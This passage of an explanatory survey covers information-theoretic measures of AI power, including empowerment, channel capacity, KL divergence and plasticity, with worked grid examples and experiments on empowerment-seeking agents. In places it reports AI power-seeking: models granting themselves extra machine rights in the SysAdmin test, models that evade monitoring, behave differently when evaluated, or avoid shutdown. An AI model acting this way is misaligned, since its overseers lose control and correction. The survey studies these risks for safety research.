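# Channel capacity and divergence from a baseline as measures of AI power

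## What a measure of AI power has to capture

A measure of AI power is a number that represents how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system can determine, or does determine, what happens around it. Researchers have built two main kinds. A capacity measure represents how many distinguishable futures the system could bring about. A divergence measure represents how far actual events depart from a baseline, such as what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Much of the mathematics behind both comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to describe communication over noisy lines.

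Power here means the ability to determine what happens, and the term is neutral. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, a philosophical account of power, points out that people may even welcome another's power over them. Concern begins with power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep more power than the assigned task needs.

### Why researchers want a number

Two worries in AI safety motivate efforts to measure power. The first is that a capable system may seek power whatever its final goal, since money, computing time and freedom from interference help with nearly anything. Several theorems support this worry, though philosophers dispute how strongly. The second is that people may hand over power bit by bit until they have too little left to stay in control. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment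 and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect both worries to measurement. Recognising that an AI is amassing power, or that many small transfers are eroding human control, requires a way to measure power.

A formula for power would also be useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. With such a formula, a developer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the system gained more power than the job required.

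Human power must be measured separately, because people can lose power without any one machine gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape its future, and argues that people can gradually lose this capacity through local delegations, many of them sensible when made. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the everyday example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone, even though the driver's goals never changed.

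In one early count, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe form of this risk appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. That figure covers only the risk visible in a transcript, because the researchers could seldom observe what users did afterwards.

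### Potential and exercised power, capability and propensity

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) opens with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would say is better to own than not, even with no bottle to open. An unused corkscrew gives its owner potential power, which is the ability to bring something about. When the owner opens a bottle, that power is exercised, because their behaviour has actually changed something.

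Both unused and exercised power matter for safety. A system that has collected passwords but used none of them has changed very little so far, but could change a great deal at any time. Oberman connects this concern about unused power to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which counts people as unfree when someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Exercised power matters because harm comes only from what actually happens.

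Neither kind of power determines what a system is inclined to do, so evaluators distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. An agent can have both a use for something and the means to take it without tending to take it. Thorstad (2026) gives an example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law.

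Capabilities and propensities also need different scales. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models more of a capability as always better, but a propensity as best within an ideal range. In its example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), so a system can go wrong by being too cautious or too reckless. In experiments on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

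Power-seeking is a propensity, and *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tests for it by putting language models in charge of a sealed-off Linux computer and comparing the access a task needs with the access the model takes. One task is to create an account for an auditor who may only read the logs; a power-seeking model would also grant itself unrestricted rights over the machine. Across seven models and 2,800 tasks, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent per model, after correction for the automated judges' errors. When the prompts explicitly called for power-seeking, the judges detected it every time, so the low rates are unlikely to be due to the test missing it. At least in routine administration, models that already had wide powers over a machine seldom took more.

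The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, draws the same distinctions. It lists "power-seeking" as a propensity, the ability to evade human oversight as a capability, and access to tools and computing power as an affordance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise holds that people would lose control of AI only if a system had sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Potential power covers capabilities and opportunity, since even a very capable system can do little if it is isolated, but it leaves out propensity. Even a perfect measure of potential power would therefore be an incomplete measure of risk. Measuring exercised power does not fill the gap, because a program that opens a dam's sluices on its operator's orders changes a whole valley without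 seeking anything.

### Agents, states and policies in a small world

To calculate any of this, researchers need a model of the world, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions available to the agent (the system whose choices are being modeled), transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action, and usually a reward for each step. The transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

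An example is a three-by-three grid surrounded by a wall, where the state is the cell the agent occupies. As in the mazes that Salge and colleagues describe, the agent can move north, south, east or west, or stay, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. "Go north until you reach the wall, then stay" is a policy. If the floor were slippery and each move failed one time in ten, the transition probabilities would reflect that.

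The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the model takes into account. It matters a good deal, as a count of the cells on which the agent could end shows:

| Starting cell | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Middle of a side | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Centre | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions but at most nine final cells, because many sequences lead to the same cell. Some models replace a fixed horizon with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives each further step less weight. The effective horizon is then about $1/(1-\gamma)$, or ten steps for $\gamma = 0.9$.

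Oberman starts from a stricter comparison than a count, on which one position is at least as powerful as another only if it offers every future that the other offers. If the futures are the cells on which the agent can end, the centre is more powerful than the corner at two steps, since its nine cells include the corner's six. At one step, neither position is at least as powerful as the other. The centre has more endings, but the agent can end in the corner if it starts there and not if it starts in the centre. Oberman's human example compares a wealthy person who cannot leave the house with a poor one who can travel. Ranking such pairs by a single number requires a further assumption about which futures count and for how much.

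### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Information theory supplies the units. The entropy of an uncertain quantity $X$ is the average surprise at learning its value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict.

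Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals, on average, about another. It is the uncertainty about $Y$ minus the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and reports the result over a noisy line that flips one report in ten. Before the report arrives, the listener has 1 bit of uncertainty about what it will be. Someone who already knew the toss would still have 0.469 bits, because the line might flip the report. The mutual information between toss and report is the difference, 0.531 bits. If the coin always lands heads, the mutual information is zero even though the line is just as good, because there is nothing to learn about the toss. Likewise, if $X$ is an agent's action and $Y$ the state that follows, their mutual information is zero when the agent always does the same thing, however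 much it could have done.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL divergence is the average extra surprise for someone who expects $Q$ when events follow $P$. If a gambler believes a coin is fair but it lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.531 bits. (This matches the figure for the bad line because mutual information is an average of KL divergences.) If the coin is fair and the gambler expects nine heads in ten, the divergence is 0.737 bits. KL divergence is therefore not symmetric, and anyone who uses it has to decide which distribution goes first. It can also be infinite, as it would be if the coin sometimes landed on its edge and the gambler gave that no chance at all. Some researchers, including Oberman, prefer total variation, the largest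 difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It never exceeds 1, and for the two coins it is 0.4.

### Two questions and four tests

One way to measure an AI agent's power is by how many different futures it could choose among. Such a measure has to account for everything the agent could do and how reliably its actions determine the result. The main capacity measure, empowerment, is the largest mutual information obtainable between an agent's actions and what follows, over all ways of choosing the actions. This maximum is called a channel capacity in information theory.

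Measuring how much a system's actions change the world requires a baseline and a way to compute distance from it, such as KL divergence or total variation. An agent that stands still for two steps in the centre of the grid could have ended on any of nine cells, but it leaves the world exactly as inaction would have. A measure can also combine potential with distance from a baseline. Oberman scores an AI adviser by the greatest departure from a person's default course that its messages could produce.

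Whichever question a measure starts from, four tests bear on whether its number deserves trust.

A measure of AI power must capture power that an AI has but doesn't use. Suppose two copies of an AI agent behave identically all week and neither touches the company's payroll, but only one has the password to it. The measure must give them different scores.

A measure of AI power that is meant to track danger has to account for the size of an effect as well as the number of options. A control panel may let its operator choose among a thousand patterns of coloured light, but a single switch that cuts off a city's electricity matters far more. To rank the switch higher, someone must specify what makes one change larger than another, either explicitly or through the choice of states.

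Every measure of AI power depends on some arbitrary modelling choices, but its ranking of systems should survive reasonable changes in them. In the grid, an agent at the centre can reach two more cells than one at the corner in one step, three more in two steps and the same number in four, and nothing about the grid makes one of those horizons correct. Dividing one cell into a hundred smaller ones would also change the counts, even though the world being modelled stayed the same. The baseline is another such choice, as is any assumption about which goals an agent is likely to have. Oberman rules out assumptions about goals from the start because critics see them as the weak point of the power-seeking theorems.

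A measure of AI power should stay accurate when a system is trained against it. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. Similarly, a system penalised for having power may lower its measured power without giving up actual power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a similar problem in language models, where penalties for evading oversight can produce models that evade the monitoring instead. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare three quantities related to human power and do not claim that any of them would be a safe objective by itself. A measure that fails this test might still be useful to people who never train systems against it, but some models can already tell when they are being evaluated and may behave differently while being measured.

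## Channel capacity from actions to outcomes

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a goal that would suit any animal or robot, whatever its body or task. The paper notes that chimpanzees compete for status, people compete for money, and good Othello players try to keep many moves available. In each case, success leaves more courses of action open. The paper's measure of this, called empowerment, counts only the effects of an agent's actions that its own sensors later register.

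Suppose an agent in state $s$ carries out a sequence of $n$ actions, $A^n = (A_1, \dots, A_n)$, after which its sensor reads $S_n$. Its $n$-step empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_n \mid s)$$

The channel is the probability of each sensor reading given each action sequence. The environment fixes these probabilities, and only $p(a^n)$, the probability of choosing each sequence, can vary. Empowerment is zero if the agent's actions don't affect the reading, and $\log_2 k$ if the agent can reliably bring about any of $k$ readings. More generally, an empowerment of $E$ bits amounts to a free choice among $2^E$ distinguishable outcomes.

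The distribution that achieves the maximum is used to measure capacity, like a test signal that an engineer sends down a cable to find out how much it can carry. It does not describe what the agent does. Empowerment therefore measures potential power, and two agents in the same state have the same empowerment even if one stands still and the other keeps moving. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the maximising distribution "a device for scoring the state", and Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, point out that the score does not specify how an agent should act. An agent that pursues empowerment needs a separate rule, such as moving to the neighbouring state with the highest score. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) proposes merging the distribution used for probing with the one used for acting, but most work keeps them separate.

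### A grid with and without noise

When each action has only one possible result, each action sequence leads to one sensor reading, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can reach. Consider a larger version of the grid from the previous section, with the same five actions and a sensor that reports the agent's position. An agent in the middle of this grid cannot reach the walls in two steps. Klyubin and colleagues give the number of cells an agent can reach in $n$ steps on open ground as $2n^2 + 2n + 1$, which is 13 cells for two steps, so the agent's empowerment is 3.70 bits. An agent that starts in a corner can reach six cells in two steps, so its empowerment is 2.58 bits.

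Suppose the floor is slippery, so that each attempted move fails one time in ten and leaves the agent where it was. An agent that tries to go north twice ends two cells north with probability 0.81, one cell north with probability 0.18, and where it started with probability 0.01. The action sequence no longer determines the final cell. The last term in $I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$, which was zero on the dry floor, is therefore positive, and the capacity falls.

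| Starting cell | Cells within reach | Dry floor | Slippery floor | Equivalent free choices on the slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open middle | 13 | 3.70 bits | 3.00 bits | 8 |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits | 2.00 bits | 4 |

The agent in the middle can still end on any of the 13 cells, but its empowerment is only that of an agent that can choose among eight cells and reach its choice with certainty. Empowerment therefore depends on how reliably an agent can produce an outcome as well as how many outcomes are possible.

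### Finding the maximum

Giving every action sequence the same probability is simpler than maximising, but on the dry floor it gives 3.54 bits for the open middle instead of 3.70. The agent is then more likely to end in some cells than others, because five of the 25 two-step sequences bring it back to its starting cell, while only one leads to the cell two steps north.

The error from weighting actions equally can be much larger. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal weights, the mutual information between action and outcome is about 0.08 bits, as if the agent had almost no influence. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can choose freely between two outcomes.

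Longer horizons make the problem worse when some states are traps. Jung and colleagues calculate this for a world with three states, one of them inescapable. In one of the other states, the agent has two actions with different outcomes, so it has two real options at every horizon. The maximised figure stays at 2, but with equal weights the apparent number of options falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, because most of the longer action sequences end in the trap.

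The standard way to find the maximum is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It has four steps:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence $a$, calculate $d(a)$, the KL divergence of its outcomes from the average outcomes under the current probabilities. A sequence with unusual results has a large $d(a)$.
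3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average of $d(a)$ stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

In the example with 100 actions, each action starts with probability 0.01. The odd action leads to a state that has an average probability of 0.01, so its divergence is $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, and step 3 multiplies its weight by 100. The weights of the other 99 hardly change. After rescaling, the odd action has probability 0.5 and the others share the remaining 0.5. Every action now has a divergence of 1 bit, so the algorithm has found the answer in one round, though it usually needs more rounds when there is noise.

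### Estimates for large worlds

Blahut–Arimoto has to list every action sequence, and with five actions there are nearly 10 million sequences of ten steps. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each state also has to be solved separately, and the solution for one state does not help with its neighbours. Jung and colleagues extended the method to continuous states by sampling possible outcomes, but the work in each round still grows with the square of the number of sequences. Salge and colleagues describe a way to reduce the work by keeping only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and building longer ones from where they end.

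Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the list by turning the calculation into a guessing game. A neural network, the decoder, receives the starting state and the final state and guesses which actions came between them. If it can guess well, different actions must have had distinguishable effects. Writing $q$ for the probabilities that the decoder assigns, and $S'$ for the final state,

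$$I(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A \mid s, S')\big]$$

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound on the mutual information, and training can raise it. The gap is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities of the actions given the final state and the decoder's predicted probabilities, so it is zero when the predictions are perfect. If the decoder ignores the final state and outputs only how often the agent takes each action, the bound is zero. Training alternates between improving the decoder and adjusting the distribution of actions. It needs only examples of what happened after various actions, not the world's transition probabilities.

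In environments small enough for Mohamed and Rezende to calculate the exact value, agents guided by the estimate behaved like agents guided by the exact value. Karl and colleagues instead approximated the outcomes with bell curves, so that a formula could replace most of the sampling, and tested this method on a simulated pendulum. Large problems remain difficult. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019), which estimates empowerment from images, notes that mutual information between quantities with many dimensions is hard to estimate even when the world's dynamics are known.

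A weak decoder makes the agent's influence look smaller than it is, so a low estimate in a risk assessment may reflect a poor decoder rather than a weak agent.

### Agents that react as they go

The original definition is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. A closed-loop version lets each action depend on what the agent has observed so far. Suppose the agent on the slippery floor wants to finish one cell north of its start after two steps. Its best fixed plan is to move north once and stay once, which succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that can see whether its first move worked, and try again if it failed, succeeds 99% of the time.

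Ordinary mutual information is the wrong tool here because it ignores the direction of influence. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever it rains has actions that share a good deal of information with the weather, but no control over it. James Massey's directed information, from 1990, deals with this by counting only what the actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations had already revealed:

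$$I(A_{1:n} \to S_{1:n}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{1:t-1})$$

Here $A_{1:t}$ means the actions from step 1 to step $t$. Philippe Capdepuy defined closed-loop empowerment as the maximum of this quantity over all ways of reacting to observations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that this maximum is never smaller than the open-loop value.

Feedback can make a large difference to empowerment, although Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that it would make little difference in most scenarios. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) simulates a windy bridge that joins a cramped area to a large open one, with water on both sides. Once in the water, the agent can do nothing more. Open-loop empowerment falls as the agent starts to cross, because many fixed plans end in the water when the wind blows, and recovers only after the middle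 of the bridge. Process empowerment, the paper's closed-loop version, rises steadily all the way across, because an agent that observes its position as it moves can correct for the wind.

Without wind, the two measures are equal. As the wind strengthens, both fall, but the open-loop value falls faster. Open-loop empowerment can therefore seriously underestimate the power of a system that notices and corrects its mistakes, as any capable AI agent does.

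Process empowerment has a flaw of its own. It is the largest mutual information between the final state and everything that came before, including the states the agent passed through as well as its actions:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\mathrm{PR}}(s_0) = \max_{\text{policies}} I(S_{T+1};\, S_{1:T}, A_{0:T} \mid s_0)$$

If a coin lands at random and then lies on a table where the agent can see it but not touch it, the coin's final position shares 1 bit with its earlier position. Process empowerment is therefore 1 bit, although the agent controls nothing. Directed information is zero, which is correct. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of noise. They chose it because an extension of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute it.

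### Plasticity, the reverse flow

Information also flows from the world to the agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this flow plasticity and measure it with directed information. An agent that always does the same thing or follows a fixed script has zero plasticity. The paper generalises directed information to compare any stretch of observations with any stretch of actions, even when the two start at different times or differ in length.

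In this framework, an agent turns a history of events into an action, and an environment turns a history into an observation. Mathematically, the two are the same kind of object, so swapping their labels turns the agent's plasticity into the environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker, each is the other's environment, and the extent to which Bob's play influences Alice is both Bob's empowerment and Alice's plasticity. Likewise, people have no empowerment over an AI system if nothing they do affects its actions.

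Abel and colleagues also prove that the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same period cannot exceed a limit that depends on the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the light switches at random, so the mouse can learn from it but cannot control it. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from the light beyond what its own actions determined. The rooms in between allow some learning and some control.

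The theorem applies to one particular agent's actual way of behaving, without taking a maximum over what the agent might have done. It therefore limits exercised power but not potential power. An agent could have great potential power and still spend the whole period responding to instructions, so the theorem does not show that a powerful AI must be hard to influence.

Plasticity can also be counterintuitive. In a fully deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity because its own actions determine everything it will observe. A chess player facing a perfectly predictable program would count as unaffected by the program's moves, even while responding to each one. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) let a plasticity-maximising agent choose between a room it could navigate freely and a room where every action sent it to a random cell, and it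 chose the random room. Plasticity in this sense measures how much unpredictable events shape an agent's actions, not how readily the agent accepts correction.

### The choice of horizon

Empowerment is calculated over a chosen number of steps, called the horizon, and this choice can reverse the ranking of two positions. With a horizon of one step, an agent at the centre of a sealed three-by-three room has 2.32 bits of empowerment, while an agent at the dead end of a five-cell corridor that opens into a hall of 100 cells has 1 bit. With a horizon of 30 steps, the agent in the room has 3.17 bits and the agent in the corridor has 6.7. If the horizon is too short, an AI agent that is one stage away from a large gain in power can look weaker than one that is permanently confined.

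A very long horizon can erase the differences in capacity between starting positions. Klyubin and colleagues mapped a maze of 100 cells at 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps, and each map picked out different features. With enough steps, the agent could reach every cell from every other, and all of them would score the same 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. Identical scores are useless as a guide to action, but they may be a correct measure of power, since an agent that can soon get anywhere has much the same power wherever it starts.

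Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount factor. They add that empowerment may not converge as the horizon grows. Suppose an agent starts in a hall between two rooms and must alternate between entering a room of its choice and returning to the hall. Its empowerment is 1 bit when the horizon is an odd number of steps, because it could end in either room, and zero when the number is even, because it always ends in the hall.

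The same example illustrates the other objection from Turner and colleagues, that empowerment covers only where the agent ends up, not its route. In two steps the agent can choose which room to visit, but empowerment does not count that choice. They construct a pair of worlds in which two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one state gives the agent more control over what happens along the way.

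Defenders have a good answer to the complaint about routes, which is to replace the final state with the whole trajectory. Turner and colleagues concede that such a change might work, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the concession. The closed-loop definition that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopt does cover whole trajectories. The agent in the hall then has the correct 1 bit after two steps. But every detour also counts as a separate future, so much of the added "power" is the ability to take different routes to the same places. On the open grid, two steps give 25 possible routes to 13 cells, so the score rises from 3.70 to 4.64 bits, and the gap widens with every further step.

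Discounting addresses the complaint about the cut-off. Lucas and Precup describe a version, from Felix Leibfried and colleagues in 2019, that adds up the information each action carries about the next state and discounts later steps. Someone still has to choose the discount factor, but it can match the one the agent uses. However, the policy being scored in this version also moves the agent through the world, so the measure no longer separates probing from acting.

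Turner and colleagues prefer their own measure, POWER, which averages how well an agent could do across many possible goals. It avoids both problems in their examples but, unlike empowerment, requires assumptions about which goals are likely.

### What counts as an action

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) call empowerment "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding", that is, to the way a modeller divides behaviour into separate actions. This criticism is partly right.

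Renaming actions does not change empowerment. Neither does adding duplicates, as the example with 100 actions shows, or adding an action whose results are only a random mixture of the results of others. Adding actions can increase empowerment only if they bring about something new, which makes it a more robust measure than a simple count of actions.

Empowerment depends on how much counts as one action. If a modeller bundles every pair of moves on the grid into a single action, one-step empowerment in the open middle rises from 2.32 to 3.70 bits, although the agent has gained no ability. Defining the horizon as a length of time, such as an hour, rather than a number of actions gives the same result for both descriptions of the grid. This works when the actions are different descriptions of the same physical abilities, but it doesn't settle which abilities to include, such as whether an AI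 agent's actions are limited to the tools its developer provided or extend to programs it could write for itself.

### What the agent senses and knows

Klyubin and colleagues designed empowerment to reflect only the influence that an agent can perceive. In one experiment, they put a box on an open grid and calculated the agent's five-step empowerment. Far from the box, the agent could reach 61 cells, which gave it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. When it could push the box and sense its position, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because each combination of the agent's position and the box's position counted as a separate outcome. When it could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere.

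Measuring outcomes through the agent's own sensor is a serious defect for AI safety, though it may be reasonable in a study of animal behaviour, because a system can do harm that it cannot detect. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes influence over the state of the world from influence over observations, and notes that poor sensing limits only the latter. An evaluator can therefore replace the agent's sensor with a list of the things that people care about, although the measure then depends on what is on the list. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, agents trained to maximise empowerment learn to ignore details that are irrelevant to control, such as a light that changes colour at random. This offers a way to avoid writing the list by hand, but it selects what the agent can control, which may differ from what matters to anyone else. Even with a perfect sensor,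 the measure does not weight outcomes by importance, so a switch with two positions counts for at most 1 bit, whatever it is connected to.

The sensor's precision is another choice. Jung and colleagues point out that when space is continuous and there is no noise, every action can have a slightly different result, so every state gets the maximum score. To prevent this, they add a little artificial noise, and the amount determines how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different.

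An agent's knowledge matters as much as its senses. One test in the previous section was whether a measure can tell apart two copies of an AI agent when only one has the payroll password. Suppose the password is a four-digit code and the system allows one attempt. If the possible actions are all the codes an agent could type, the basic definition gives both copies the same empowerment, because both can physically type the right digits. Turner and colleagues notice the same difficulty with POWER. Some choice of ticket would win the lottery, but it seems wrong to say that this gives a person the power to win it.

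Salge and colleagues describe a variant that solves the problem by calculating the channel from what the agent knows rather than from the true state of the world. For the copy without the password, every code has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of working, so its empowerment over the payroll is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. The copy with the password can open the payroll or leave it closed, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Empowerment can therefore pass the test, but only if the evaluator has an accurate account of what each system knows.

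## What agents do when they maximise capacity

An agent whose only reward is its own empowerment seeks power by design. Experiments with such agents can therefore test whether empowerment is a good measure of power, but not whether systems trained for other purposes would seek power too. Empowerment tracks something close to power if an agent that maximises it ends up with tools, safety and control over its surroundings. If the agent just twitches on the spot, the measure could mislead anyone who uses it to assess risk.

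Many of these agents follow the short-sighted rule of moving to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment. An agent that uses 15-step empowerment compares the states one step away by how much it could do from each in 15 steps, but it does not search 15 steps ahead for a better state.

### Early maps of boxes and mazes

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of every cell in small grid worlds and mapped the results. The experiments involved no behaviour, but the maps show where an empowerment-seeking agent would go.

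Their pushable box raised the agent's empowerment nearby as long as the agent could sense it. An immovable box lowered nearby five-step empowerment from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86, because it put up to three of the 61 cells out of reach. The formula was the same in both cases, and only the physics differed. An agent that moved to where empowerment was highest would approach movable objects and avoid immovable ones. In the maze, cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have the shortest average distance to all other cells, so the agent would wait somewhere central.

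Klyubin and colleagues also suggested how to include a predator. Once the agent is dead, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. They wrote that, under their principle, someone who doesn't know what to do should choose actions that lead to "higher status, more power, money and control". The maps are now mainly of historical interest, but later experiments with moving agents confirmed much of what they implied.

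### Staying alive and keeping options open

Jung and colleagues used empowerment to control three simulated physical systems often used as benchmarks. The simplest is a pole on a hinge, with a motor too weak to lift the pole in one sweep. The agent could apply five levels of force and used three-step empowerment, which covers 125 plans. It rocked the hanging pole back and forth, swung it up and kept it balanced. A controller explicitly optimised to get the pole upright quickly behaved in nearly the same way. Three-step empowerment also kept a bicycle upright from a wide range of starting leans, and five-step empowerment brought a two-link gymnast on a high bar into a handstand.

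*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) also reports balancing an inverted pendulum without a task reward, and it attributes such results to sensitivity. A slight push to an upright pole soon greatly changes where it ends up, whereas a hanging pole settles back after any slight push. An agent can therefore reach more distinguishable futures from a sensitive state.

The agents had more help than the lack of a task reward suggests. For each system, Jung and colleagues looked for the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect, and they set the step length and the amount of artificial noise by trial and error. They also gave the gymnast a ready-made balancing action, because full force in one direction or the other could not hold a handstand. The tasks also suited empowerment, which Jung and colleagues concede would fail if the target were a pole leaning at some other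 angle.

In a further test, the agent had to learn the pendulum's physics as it went. It reached steady behaviour after 3 episodes. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that pursued the explicit goal, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the space. It then did somewhat better by the standard of that goal (78 against 56). The set-up partly explains the difference in speed, because the empowerment agent used a smooth model that generalises from a few samples, while RMAX had to explore cell by cell and also discover where the goal was.

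The most robust finding in this literature is that agents maximising empowerment avoid death. A fallen bicycle, for example, stays down whatever the rider does, so its empowerment is zero and the agent steers away from falling. The finding appears in physical simulations and games, with exact and learned models, and at horizons of three steps or more. It is partly built in, because a designer has to decide that a dead agent has no choices. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) argues similarly that the apparently goal-directed behaviour of a related kind of agent depends on a "survival instinct" implicit in how the model divides the world into actions and states.

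An AI system that maximises empowerment will also avoid being switched off if, in its model, being off is a state with no exit. It does so for the same reason that an agent avoids crashing the bicycle, and needs no separate desire to survive. If the model includes a restart within the horizon, being switched off reduces the system's empowerment by less.

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024, first posted in 2022), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues found that keeping options open is different from using them. They compared empowerment with a rival principle, maximum occupancy, which rewards an agent for the variety of the actions it takes and, in some versions, of the states that follow. Their first test world had four rooms with food in a corner of each, and an agent that ran out of energy could no longer move. An agent guided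 by five-step empowerment alternated between the centre of a room, where it had the most places to go, and the food. The occupancy agent wandered through all four rooms and headed straight for food when its energy was low.

The second test was a cart carrying a pole that must not tip more than 36 degrees. With three-step empowerment, the agent held the pole upright and moved predictably, much like an agent rewarded simply for staying alive. The occupancy agent let the pole swing from side to side.

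The comparison is somewhat unfair to empowerment, since the occupancy agent considered an unlimited (though discounted) future and the empowerment agent looked only three or five steps ahead. With a longer horizon, the empowerment agent might have left its room. But the contrast also follows from the definitions, since empowerment doesn't reward an agent for using its options. Keeping options open in this way only weakly resembles power-seeking, because the agent protects its position but takes nothing and changes little.

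### Altering the world to gain options

Agents that can rearrange their surroundings behave more like power-seekers. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) built a small three-dimensional world of earth blocks, inspired by Minecraft. The agent had twelve actions, including moving, picking up a block, placing it and destroying it. Its empowerment covered 15 steps and counted only the positions it could reach. Since there are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 actions, the researchers sampled 1,000 at random for each estimate.

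The same controller first ran in three different bodies, for 1,000 turns each. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and built staircases with the earth. A flying agent, for which blocks were only obstacles, cleared a shaft down the middle and destroyed the blocks it removed. An agent that could not climb mostly stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of a hole.

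In another world, a stream of deadly lava cut the agent off from most of the land. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed within about 50 turns. It built this bridge without planning to, because holding a block increased the number of positions it could reach, and placing the block over the lava a little later increased that number again. When the lava spread across the ground instead, the agent made an island, dug a sealed cave or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. It survived in all of about 50 trials.

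The bridge is a small example of the behaviour predicted in arguments about power-seeking. The agent acquired blocks because of what it could do with them later, even though the measure did not reward owning them. But the world was tiny and contained no other agents, and the agent had a perfect model of it.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the first two of those limits. They used a fast version of Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent sees only part of the world, as 1,345 numbers, and has to learn by trial and error what its 17 actions do.

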